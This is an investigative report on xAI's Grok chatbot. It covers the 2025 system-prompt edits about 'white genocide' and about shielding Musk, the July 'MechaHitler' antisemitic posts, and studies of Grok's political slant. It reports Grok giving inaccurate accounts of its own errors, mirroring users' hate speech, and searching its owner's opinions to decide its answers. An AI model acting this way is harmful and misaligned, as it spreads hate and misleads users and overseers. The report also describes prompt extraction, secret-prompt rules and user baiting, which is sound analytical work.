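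The system prompt is a partial exception, because it is part of the text the model is given and the model can sometimes repeat it. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci got Grok to produce what it presented as the altered instruction. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* quotes it as telling Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". This would explain the off-topic replies perfectly, but the close fit is also a reason for suspicion. The replies were already widely discussed on X, and a model inventing an instruction to explain them would produce something very similar. xAI has never published the real wording, so nobody outside the company can check.

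Outsiders could make that check after an earlier incident, and on that occasion Grok's account of its instructions was right.

### The February precedent

In February 2025, the week xAI released Grok 3, a user asked it to name the biggest spreader of disinformation on X and to show the instructions it was following. Grok called Musk "a notable contender". Euronews (2025) reported from an archived conversation that it also recited the instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Several users found the same instruction, and Babuschkin, the chief engineer, confirmed it was real and blamed the recruit from OpenAI.

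Babuschkin presented the affair as a success. "If you ask me, the system is working as it should," he wrote in a post quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), adding that he was glad the company kept its prompts open. But users could see them only by talking Grok into reciting them. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), the same prompt told Grok never to display it, which Babuschkin described as a precaution against accidental leaks into answers. Once the line shielding Musk was gone, Euronews found Grok naming him without hesitation.

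By 13 April Grok had stopped naming him. It now said the biggest spreader was hard to identify, and it questioned what counts as misinformation. The Decoder got this answer from both Grok 2 and Grok 3, however it phrased the question. xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed, which led The Decoder to suspect fine-tuning or some other control that outsiders can't see. An ordinary model update or different search results might also explain the shift. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when somebody asked for more openness about such controls.

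In both incidents, someone edited the prompt in a way that suited Musk, users found out before xAI said anything, and xAI attributed the edit to a person acting without permission. The Decoder reported that reviewers missed the February change, which went live as part of a larger update. xAI said that someone bypassed the reviewers in May.

The February line was more competent censorship than the May edit. It affected only questions about misinformation and worked by leaving sources out, so the answers looked normal and users had to ask for the instructions to discover it. The May edit was easy to notice because it also affected replies to unrelated posts, including a kitten video. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, most readers would have had no reason to suspect anything.

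### The Holocaust reply

On Thursday 15 May, after the South African replies had stopped, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had killed. Grok attributed a figure of around six million to historical records, then said it was sceptical because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Independent (2025) notes that the reply also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable and condemned the genocide. The figure Grok doubted is based on Nazi Germany's own documents and on population data from before and after the war, and the US State Department counts gross minimization of the number of victims as a form of Holocaust denial.

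Grok then attributed the reply to a "programming error" of 14 May, writing that an unauthorized change had caused it "to question mainstream narratives". Some news reports attributed this explanation to xAI, but the words The Guardian quotes are Grok's. Futurism found another answer in which Grok called the reply "nuanced, not skeptical". According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not clarified whether the reply was connected to the edit.

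The prompts that xAI had just published suggest a simpler cause. They included the line "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". xAI had approved this wording itself, and it was still in force when reporters read it. A model that applies such instructions to everything will apply them to the Holocaust, and Grok was applying them very widely. The New York Times found it warning a user that mainstream accounts of the actor Timothée Chalamet's career "may not reflect the full truth". Grok told another user that the attempt to assassinate Trump in 2024 had probably been staged.

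The Decoder thought that the edit of 14 May might have had a lingering effect. That is possible, but xAI's statement described an order to give one specific response, and the published prompt is enough to explain Grok's doubts about Chalamet. If so, the more disturbing answer of the week came from an instruction that xAI had approved. A similar approved line, about politically incorrect claims, was in the prompt when Grok's antisemitic posts appeared in July.

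### What xAI never disclosed

xAI has never publicly identified who made the change, or explained what happened to that person afterwards. It hasn't released the text of the altered prompt or described how anyone got around the review. In February, Babuschkin had at least offered a motive and a previous employer.

Several outlets reported that xAI had blamed an employee, and CNN attributed the phrase "rogue employee" to the company. But xAI's statement mentions employees only in the passage about future checks, and the word "rogue" came from @grok. Gizmodo noticed the statement's careful wording and suspected that the company was protecting its owner.

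Musk had a motive, since Grok had publicly corrected him the day before, and he has a record of such interventions. In 2023, after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than his own, he flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to its algorithm. The time of the edit, 3:15 a.m. in California, proves little either way, though it prompted jokes about Musk's late nights. He was travelling with Trump's delegation to Qatar, where it was early afternoon. Gizmodo conceded that it had no proof against him, and that staff who saw him lose an argument with Grok might have tried to help without being asked. VentureBeat thought it might equally have been a disgruntled employee making a point, or an experiment that went wrong.

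Within days of xAI putting its prompts on GitHub, a programmer with no connection to the company submitted a change instructing Grok to "always regard claims of 'white genocide' in South Africa as true". An xAI engineer accepted the change, but the company reversed it before it reached X.

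## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

A month after the South African replies, Musk complained that Grok kept "parroting legacy media". Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that on 21 June Musk asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", so that xAI could train Grok on them. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real, that Michelle Obama is a man and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of deaths. NDTV reported that Musk also promised an upgrade because existing models had "far too much garbage" in them. According to VentureBeat, Gary Marcus called the plan "Straight out of 1984" and accused Musk of rewriting history because he couldn't get Grok to share his beliefs.

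On Friday 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users should notice a difference. Over the holiday weekend xAI added two lines to Grok's published system prompt, instructing it to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

Users noticed a difference in Grok's replies. Mowshowitz's *No, Grok, No* collects early examples that were partisan but not yet hateful. When a user asked whether electing more Democrats would be a bad thing, Grok said yes and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In a thread about Hollywood, Grok complained of anti-white stereotypes in films, and a user asked whether a particular group was putting them there. Grok answered that Jewish executives dominated the major studios and discussed theories about their motives. Agence Europe's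 *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* dates the first antisemitic replies to that weekend, at least a day before the software change that xAI later blamed.

### Sixteen hours

xAI made that change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July, and it ran for sixteen hours. By that count it ended at about 6 p.m. on Tuesday in New York. Czopek's times agree. Around six, Grok called its earlier posts "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration", which was wrong, since xAI had not yet replaced the model. An hour later the account announced that xAI was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The company then turned off text replies, and for a while Grok could answer only with pictures. On Wednesday xAI launched Grok 4, as it had already planned to do. It apologized late on Friday night, in posts that carry the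 date 12 July.

The most notorious exchange began after a troll using the name Cindy Steinberg called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". A user then showed Grok a screenshot of a woman and asked who she was. Grok identified her as Steinberg, although her name tag showed a different name, and added, "that surname? Every damn time". Antisemites use the phrase to suggest that Jews are behind whatever has gone wrong, and Grok explained this in a cheerful tone to people who asked. Another user asked which twentieth-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem. Grok chose Hitler, CBS News reported. When somebody asked why, it recommended camps "and worse".

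Grok also adopted the name "MechaHitler", a robotic Hitler in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*. A user had apparently asked it to choose between that name and a mocking Jewish one. Mowshowitz concedes that the common description of Grok as "proclaiming itself" MechaHitler is a stretch, but only a slight one, because such a simple trick would not have worked on any other leading chatbot.

Users also got Grok to write violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a policy researcher in Minnesota, who said he was "more than game" for a lawsuit. Grok produced sexual comments about Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive. She resigned on July 9 without giving a reason.

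Grok behaved like a Nazi in only some of its conversations. Mowshowitz found that during the same days it also criticized Trump for cutting the National Weather Service, and he noted that by all reports the private Grok app behaved normally. Any explanation therefore has to account for why the fault affected only the public bot, and only some of its threads.

### Abuse in Polish and Turkish

In Poland, Grok's main target was Donald Tusk, the prime minister. In one reply, it called him several obscene names and a traitor who had sold the country to Germany and the European Union. Most @grok replies reach almost nobody beyond the person who asked, but this one had more than 880,000 views before X deleted it, according to Notes from Poland. Law and Justice, the main opposition party, regularly makes the same accusation against Tusk. Yet Grok also abused Mateusz Morawiecki, a former prime minister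 from that party, and said he had got rich on EU funds. It wrote the crudest post about Tusk and his wife in reply to a user who wanted the story of their marital troubles in the style of a gangster film.

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's deputy prime minister and minister for digital affairs, said he was "disgusted". PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model* quotes him calling the posts "a new level of hate speech" directed by algorithms and reports that he warned Poland could ban X. On 9 July he wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, and asked her to investigate a breach of the Digital Services Act. Heise's *Anti-Semitic attacks by X-KI Grok* quotes his complaint of "erratic replies". The act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content, so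 the antisemitic posts gave his letter stronger grounds than the insults to prime ministers, which the act doesn't forbid. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of X over Grok in January 2026, mainly because of sexualized images. Gawkowski said it had done so at Poland's request, PAP reported.

On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara blocked access to some of Grok's posts, and the city's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) described the order as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool. The authorities cited insults to President Erdoğan, religious values and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic. One post was a Turkish poem threatening Erdoğan, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk's xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025). Bianet, a Turkish news site, reported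 a nationwide ban on Grok itself, but Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites Yaman Akdeniz, a specialist in internet law at Istanbul Bilgi University, who said the court had blocked about fifty posts. Turkish authorities often block news sites and social networks, and insulting the president can bring a prison sentence, so a Turkish court might have blocked much milder posts too.

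The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, called Grok's posts "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic, plain and simple". Reuters reported in *Musk's AI firm deletes posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025) that X began deleting them after complaints from users and the League. A US federal agency also cancelled a contract to give its staff access to Grok.

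### The public instruction

Reporters first suspected the "politically incorrect" instruction, because it was public and had appeared only days earlier. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a developer who encourages political incorrectness will get a great many politically incorrect posts.

Mowshowitz didn't believe that this line could have done so much damage. He was "very confident" that adding it to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have produced nothing similar, though he was judging from experience and reported no test. He also reproduced an observation by Wyatt Walls, an X user who follows prompt changes, that xAI had made a larger edit that weekend and removed warnings to be careful with X posts and web search results. The two changes could have worked together. A model instructed to distrust the media,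 and no longer warned about X posts, will tend to treat what people on X write about Hollywood as true. That would account fairly well for the weekend's replies, which came before Monday night's update.

There is better evidence that the line was not sufficient to cause the posts, because xAI later restored a version of it and Grok 4 ran on such a prompt without a repeat of 8 July. The company had deleted the line from the published prompt during the cleanup. It reportedly returned on 15 July, although The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* already lists it among the revised instructions in its account of the apology. The new version calls for support from "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces a Grok 4 prompt from that summer that includes the instruction.

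Several other changes confound this comparison. Grok 4 was a different model, and xAI said it had started to filter hate speech before Grok posted. The prompt also had new rules, including one to reject vulgar material that Grok had produced earlier. The "politically incorrect" instruction may have made the July posts more likely, but it has since been in use without causing anything comparable.

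xAI never named it as a cause. The apology blamed a similar sentence from a different set of instructions, and many accounts have treated the two as one.

### The instructions restored by mistake

According to the apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces at length, the fault lay in "an upstream code path", the software that assembles @grok's instructions before the model receives them. The 7 July update had restored "deprecated" instructions, which xAI had retired, and three of them caused the harm. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the post engaging.

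xAI said that these lines led Grok to set aside its "core values" for the sake of an engaging answer, and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, "including any hate speech". The instruction about tone was especially harmful because it gave earlier posts priority over a responsible answer or a refusal.

The thread is part of the text that the model continues. If it is full of jokes about Jewish surnames and the developer has asked for the same tone, the most fitting continuation is another such joke. Once Grok posts it, that joke is also part of the thread when somebody asks a follow-up question. According to Mowshowitz, the model then in effect predicts what else a writer who said that would say, "and that gets super ugly". This may be how a remark about a surname led Grok to recommend camps within a few replies.

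Mirroring also explains the range of Grok's targets better than politics does. An instruction to offend the politically correct might produce attacks on Tusk, whom the Polish right hates, but it doesn't easily explain the attacks on Morawiecki or the poem against Erdoğan. A bot that adopts its users' tone will insult anyone they want insulted, in their own language. It would also behave worse on X than in the private app, where no strangers' posts surround the question.

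xAI says the restored lines were not active until Monday night, so they can't explain the earlier replies about Hollywood. The company presented 8 July as an accident with a single cause, but it looks more like an accident on top of a deliberate change that was already producing antisemitic answers.

Outsiders also have to take xAI's diagnosis on trust. The company said it had identified the lines responsible through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, engineers remove one component at a time and see whether the fault disappears. Running all eight combinations of the three lines on the same few hundred threads would have shown how often Grok produced hate speech with and without each line, but xAI published no such counts.

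The closest outside experiment, by Kröger and Barkett, tested whether an observer could detect a politically motivated prompt edit from a chatbot's answers alone. They wrote a second version of xAI's published prompt for Grok 4 that kept its structure but favoured a conservative Christian outlook, then asked the model five general questions under each prompt. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compared the averages of the two groups. They then shuffled the answers between the groups many times to see how often chance alone would produce so large a difference. The test detected the change in all 37 comparisons where the prompts differed and raised no false alarms in the 13 where they were the same.

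One edit to a long, realistic prompt measurably changes Grok 4's answers. But the test is extremely sensitive. Kröger and Barkett note that even a spelling mistake in a prompt can produce a positive result, so a detected change might be trivial. They also didn't test the July instructions or Grok 3, the model running on 8 July. The experiment makes xAI's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that those three lines could make an otherwise sound model praise Hitler.

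### What the users contributed

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This has some merit, because thousands of people were trying to make Grok say appalling things, had unlimited attempts, and shared only their successes. Mowshowitz warns that a post can contain instructions invisible to other readers, so a screenshot may not show what prompted Grok's reply. Bianet reported that the vulgar Turkish replies followed questions about political and religious figures.

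The user who asked about the woman in the screenshot requested only a name, and Grok added the remark about her surname unprompted. People had been baiting chatbots for years. In 2016, they got Microsoft's Tay to praise Hitler in less than a day. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) compares the two incidents and cites an academic named Hall, who considers chatbots that take in live posts riskier than others. Trolls tried the same things on Grok the week before and the week after, but they succeeded on 8 July because xAI had changed how Grok handled their posts.

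Research on Grok's everyday replies supports the idea that it picks up its users' tone. *@GrokSet* describes running a toxicity detector over a collection of Grok's replies. The detector flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, and three people read them all. Toxic replies were rarely unprompted. Some followed requests to play a character. One user, for example, asked Grok to translate an Indian politician's condolences for flood victims in Nepal with curse words, in the manner of the rapper Snoop Dogg. In other cases, Grok mirrored the user's language. One person swore at Grok while asking why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, and Grok replied with a correct explanation of muscle proteins that was full of swearing.

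This was mostly harmless, and it shows that Grok also imitated people's manners outside the sixteen hours when the retired instructions were active. The 0.09% rate is not a reliable measure of what happened on 8 July, though, because the detector found no threats and no attacks on anyone's identity in a period that includes the praise of Hitler. Either X had deleted those posts before the team could collect them, or the software missed them. The researchers call their rate a lower bound because of such deletions.

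*ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations with several chatbots, classed 11% to 13% of Grok conversations as toxic, the highest share of any service, compared with 3% to 4% for the search chatbot Perplexity. Across 14,380 Grok conversations, the toxicity of users' messages and the toxicity of Grok's replies had a correlation of 0.565, so ruder users generally got ruder answers. It is hard to establish which influenced the other, because Grok may copy its users, but a product sold as rude may also attract people who want to be rude to it.

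### What the model had learned

The apology said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Musk blamed the model the same day. In a post that Maginative (2025) reproduces, he wrote, "It is surprisingly hard to avoid both woke libtard cuck and mechahitler!" He said he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but "too much garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level". He promised that the next version would be much better.

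The two statements are compatible if they explain different things. xAI was explaining what had changed on 7 July, and nobody retrained the foundation model that night. Musk was explaining why no wording of the prompt gave him the politics he wanted. But the apology suggests that the model was sound, and Musk's post contradicts that. If a model praises Hitler when instructed to be fearless and engaging, its training has linked fearlessness with writers who admire him.

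Language models' training data certainly contains some extremist text. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an openly available training collection of about three trillion tokens (words and parts of words). They used several AI classifiers to look for extremist speech under three definitions, and another model to check the results. With the two newest classifiers, between 150 and 241 documents remained after the check, depending on the classifier and the definition, or about one in a thousand. Mattheis, who specializes in extremism, then read thirty of these documents. She judged ten to be extremist, nine of them right-wing, and another six to be hate speech. The rest included news stories and political arguments that were merely angry.

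They estimate, conservatively in their view, that the full collection holds hundreds of thousands of such documents. Dolma is not Grok's training data, which xAI has never published, but much of Dolma comes from general web page collections that most developers probably use. Grok also learned from X, and Beacken and Becker, who study online antisemitism, argue that it reflects what people post there. In July 2025, a group of US senators asked xAI what it did to keep antisemitic material out of its training sets (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

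Bad training text can't be the whole explanation, because rival models are trained on much the same web text. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) describes repeatedly asking models to make a hostile statement more toxic. Google's PaLM 2 and several others eventually produced Holocaust denial and calls to exterminate Jews, which the researchers took as a sign of antisemitic training text. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 did not, though they too had been trained on vast amounts of web text, so the difference probably came from the further training their developers gave them.

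On 13 July Musk wrote that the middle ground was so hard to reach because the internet holds a vast amount of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller amount of right-wing nonsense, with little in between. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" gave Mowshowitz's readers a more technical explanation. According to roon, the assistant that developers train out of a language model sounds like the authoritative parts of the web, such as Wikipedia and newspapers, and inherits their liberal outlook. A developer can tell it to be right-wing in the prompt, but the result will be "a clownish insecure bundle of internal contradictions". Doing it properly, in roon's view, takes thousands of carefully written examples of good answers to touchy questions.

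On this view, Musk's two extremes have a common cause. The model has learned many styles of writing, and a short instruction to avoid one doesn't specify which to use instead. People who write constantly about offending the politically correct are an unrepresentative sample of conservatives. The writer Byrne Hobart made a similar point about surnames. Hardly anyone writes that an author has an Irish or Russian name and that it makes no difference to them, so text that comments on surnames comes disproportionately from people who hate some group.

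xAI may also have fine-tuned the model before 4 July, as Musk's request for politically incorrect facts suggests it intended to. Mowshowitz considers this the likeliest explanation if the prompts were not enough. He points to research on "emergent misalignment", in which a model that researchers train to do one bad thing, such as writing insecure computer code, starts to behave like a villain in general and may even praise Nazis. If the private app ran on the same model, its good behaviour is evidence against a purely trained-in fault, though a tendency from training might have needed the public bot's instructions to bring it out. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, suspects both the prompt and new training data and adds a third influence, that Grok was trying to be like Musk. Mowshowitz's collection includes one strange reply in which it wrote about the sex offender Jeffrey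 Epstein in the first person, as though it were Musk.

On the available evidence, the restored instructions were the immediate cause of Grok's antisemitic posts on 8 July, which it wrote in response to users. The weekend's edits had already moved Grok towards the same conspiracy theories. How much its training contributed is the least certain part, because only xAI could run the July prompt on another model, and it has published no such test.

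### Why Grok 4 repeated the name

Within days of its launch on 9 July, Grok 4 was also calling itself Hitler. It consistently gave that answer when users asked only for its surname, as *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reported. The cause this time was its web search, which had turned up the MechaHitler meme, and Grok 4 mistook the meme for information about itself. This happened without a hostile thread or an instruction to offend anyone, and a model with no antisemitic text in its training could have made the same mistake. X had deleted many of the original posts, but what other people had written about them was still online.

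xAI fixed this with another line in the prompt, which Willison copied from GitHub. For questions about Grok's "identity, behavior, or preferences", it says, outside sources on the web and X "cannot be trusted", and Grok should avoid searching them. That is sensible advice for a surname. But a question about whether Grok had praised Hitler is also a question about its behaviour, and the accurate answer was in the news reports that the line tells Grok not to trust. xAI later extended the ban on searching with three more words: "even when asked".

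## How far Grok's answers follow its owner

Musk began trying to change Grok's politics within weeks of its launch, and the prompt edits of July 2025 were part of that effort. In December 2023 David Rozado, a researcher who measures political bias in language models, gave Grok the Political Compass, an online quiz of about sixty questions that scores people from left to right on economics and from authoritarian to libertarian on social policy. Grok scored as left-wing and libertarian, close to ChatGPT and apparently a little further left. According to Business Insider, Musk thought the chart of the results was exaggerated, but he promised "immediate action to shift Grok closer to politically neutral".

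Rozado then gave eleven such tests to 24 language models. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reported that most of them, including Grok, gave answers the tests classed as left of centre. Marginal Revolution's *What is the political orientation of GROK?* (2023) quotes Rozado's summary that Grok's political answers "tend to often be left of center", and adds that the tests need many caveats. By February 2025 Musk was blaming such answers on "so much woke content on the internet", according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*.

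Musk's efforts to change Grok could have made it less biased, given it a different bias, or brought it closer to his own opinions. Researchers and reporters have since tested for all three.

### What the prompt edits changed

In September 2025 The New York Times tried to trace the changes edit by edit. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, and sent them to Grok through its programming interface. Before the questions, they inserted system prompts that xAI had used on different dates, which let them recreate the chatbot's earlier behaviour. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes the method and several of the answers. Some of the changes followed complaints by Musk.

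| Question | Earlier answer | Musk's complaint | Later answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has the left or the right been more violent since 2016? | 16 May prompt: can't say "without neutral statistics" | June: Grok is "parroting legacy media" | 6 July prompt: the left, by number of incidents |
| What is the greatest threat to Western civilization? | July: misinformation and disinformation | The answer is "idiotic" and he will fix it in the morning | Next day: low fertility |
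| How many genders are there? | 8 July: "potentially infinite" | None reported | 11 July: two, and the earlier idea is "subjective fluff" |

In June, Musk complained about a public reply in which Grok said that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. The July answer counted incidents instead of deaths, so the two replies don't strictly contradict each other, but someone who read only the second would get the opposite impression.

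The fertility answer is the strongest evidence of the three that Grok follows Musk. Many conservatives distrust the media or believe there are two genders, but few would name low birth rates as the greatest threat to the West. Musk has warned about them for years. WBUR (2025), which interviewed the Times reporter Kate Conger, also noted that the new answer matched his position.

By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). The leftward shift is an odd result of a deliberate push to the right. A likely reason is that the prompt gave general advice, such as not to trust the media blindly, without specifying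 how it applied to abortion. Later edits moved Grok back towards neutral, according to Digital Watch's *Musk’s influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate*.

The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the public version's slant came from those instructions. "Neutral" is relative, however, since most tests place ChatGPT and Gemini somewhat to the left.

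### Where other tests place Grok

Later in 2025, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, repeated part of Rozado's work. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compares seven chatbots on the Political Compass and on a sixteen-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. The researchers asked each question three times in fresh conversations and used the most common answer. Of the five mainstream chatbots, only Grok had moved noticeably to the right on the Political Compass since Rozado's tests. But it still came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz.

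Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning. The Times's results suggest that prompts alone could have caused much of it. xAI had also replaced the foundation model more than once since 2023, and two quiz results aren't enough to separate these causes. The results do show that Musk had not produced a consistently conservative chatbot. Gab, a right-wing social network, had come much closer with its chatbot Arya, which gave conservative answers to almost everything. But Arya changed its answer on 42.5% of the questions when the researchers repeated them, and it sometimes wrote "agreeStrongly" instead of "strongly agree".

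In a larger test from July 2025, the software-testing company Promptfoo gave four models 2,500 political statements and told them to agree or disagree without hedging. Another model rated each answer from 0 (strongly right-wing) to 1 (strongly left-wing). Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that all four models averaged left of centre. Grok 4 scored 0.655, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4 at 0.646 and to the right of GPT-4.1 at 0.745.

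Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 had almost equal averages, but about 68% of Grok's answers were at one extreme or the other, compared with 39% of Claude's. Only about 2% of Grok's were in the middle. It strongly agreed that corporate taxes should be lower and also that companies should share their profits with workers. The ban on hedging pushed every model towards the extremes, so the 68% is weak evidence of how Grok answers in ordinary conversations. The gap between Grok and Claude is more informative, because both had the same instructions. On this evidence, Grok 4 was not less biased than Claude.

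More recent evidence comes from Sweden, which held a general election in September 2026. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compares six models' positions on 107 political propositions. Grok's ranking of the propositions had the lowest average correlation with the other models' rankings, at 0.627. That is still fairly strong, so Grok often agreed with the others about which propositions deserved more support.

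On immigration and crime, Grok mostly took the same side as the other models but went further. It scored +1.43 on immediate deportation for minor offences and +1.40 on imprisoning children, while the others averaged +0.63 on both. On a third legal gender it took the opposite side, at −0.46 against +0.83. Sweden has its own parties and political disputes, so an adjustment that xAI had made only for American arguments might not have carried over. Grok's distinct positions on several of the same themes suggest a fairly general difference from its rivals.

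### Balance and refusal

These tests measure slant, meaning which side a chatbot takes when it takes one. In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of whether a chatbot helps both sides equally well. Each of its 1,350 pairs of prompts asked about the same issue from a left-leaning and a right-leaning position. Claude graded whether the two answers in a pair were equal in depth, engagement and quality of analysis (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Grok 4 scored 96%, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97%. Claude scored about 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

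Anthropic competes with xAI and had no reason to flatter Grok, so the result is more credible. But differences of a point or two among the top scores mean little. AiNews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* notes that the models ran with different system prompts and settings. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and the two graders sometimes disagreed about what counts as balance. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* says GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

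A chatbot can score high for balance and still have a strong slant. If one user asks for an essay in favour of lower corporate taxes, another asks for an essay against them, and both essays are equally good, the chatbot gets full marks on Anthropic's test. But when Promptfoo's test makes it choose a side, the same chatbot may favour lower taxes every time and score as strongly right-wing.

xAI's own advertising emphasized the choosing. When it promoted Grok 4.20 in early 2026, Musk shared a comparison in which several chatbots had to say "yes" or "no" to whether Trump is racist. Grok said no, and the other three declined to give a one-word answer. Asked whether Trump was right to authorize strikes on Iran, Grok said yes and ChatGPT said no, while Gemini and Claude called the matter too nuanced. These examples come from Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke'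 platform*, where an xAI spokesperson calls Grok "the only non-woke AI in existence". Whether a president was right to start a war is partly a question of values, so this answer, like the one about stolen land, shows which side Grok takes and not how accurate it is.

Refusals also distort the measurement of slant. In the Brookings tests, Gemini consistently refused to answer the quizzes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused or said it was picking an option arbitrarily. A quiz can't detect slant in a chatbot that never answers, even if the chatbot learned one in training. Grok's slant is easier to detect because it answers readily.

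FitzGerald and colleagues studied how chatbots respond to conspiracy theories, including how they avoid or soften an answer. They posted the study in November 2025, but the data date from a year earlier, before Grok 3 existed. For Grok, they tested Grok-2 Mini in its default and Fun modes. They sorted the replies into ten categories, including whether a reply countered the theory with facts, refused to engage, gave the theory and the evidence equal weight, or played down the theory's seriousness.

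Gemini avoided 36 questions, many of them about politics, by giving stock replies. Grok's default mode usually described the theory and often rebutted it, but also tended to give both sides. Fun mode gave both sides more consistently, rarely took a position and joked about serious subjects. When users asked where to learn more about 9/11 as an "inside job", it said it had debunked the idea and then recommended websites that promote it, noting that others had criticized the sites. Even Fun mode didn't give both sides equal weight when a question falsely implicated Israel in the attacks.

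Fun mode did not simply repeat its owner's politics. One of the nine theories was that Trump or his advisers, including Musk, had rigged the 2024 election. A chatbot that followed Musk's views would have rejected this, but fun mode answered that where there is smoke "there could be fire, or it could just be someone burning their toast". Its fault was flippancy, which Rozado's tests would count as neither left nor right.

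### How Grok 4 came to look up Musk's opinions

Musk shares many views with the American right, so a general shift to the right in Grok's answers can't show whether it follows him in particular. Grok 4 provided more direct evidence in its first days, when users could read its reasoning and see what it searched for. Willison (2025) reproduces a complete example in *Grok*, a post of 11 July. He had asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported "in the Israel vs Palestine conflict".

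Grok began its reasoning by writing that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help because the topic was controversial. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, then searched X for posts from his account that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned ten web pages and nineteen posts. Grok wrote that Musk's view "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

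Other people got similar results. Jeremy Howard, the data scientist who first documented the behaviour, found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict concerned Musk's views. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) also reports that TechCrunch reproduced the searches on several other controversial topics. Grok did not always search for Musk's views, though. In one case it looked for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine".

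Willison found no sign that xAI had ordered the searches. He got Grok to recite its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. The system prompt instructed Grok to find sources representing all parties on controversial questions. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok ran five general searches and gave a long comparison of the arguments instead of the single word he had requested. Grok seemed to search for Musk's views only when asked for its own opinion.

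Willison guessed that Grok could identify itself as xAI's product and Musk as xAI's owner, and so treated his opinion as the nearest thing to its own. He thought there was a good chance this was unintended. Four days later, xAI confirmed most of this account, adding that the model had reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion and had searched "to align itself with the company".

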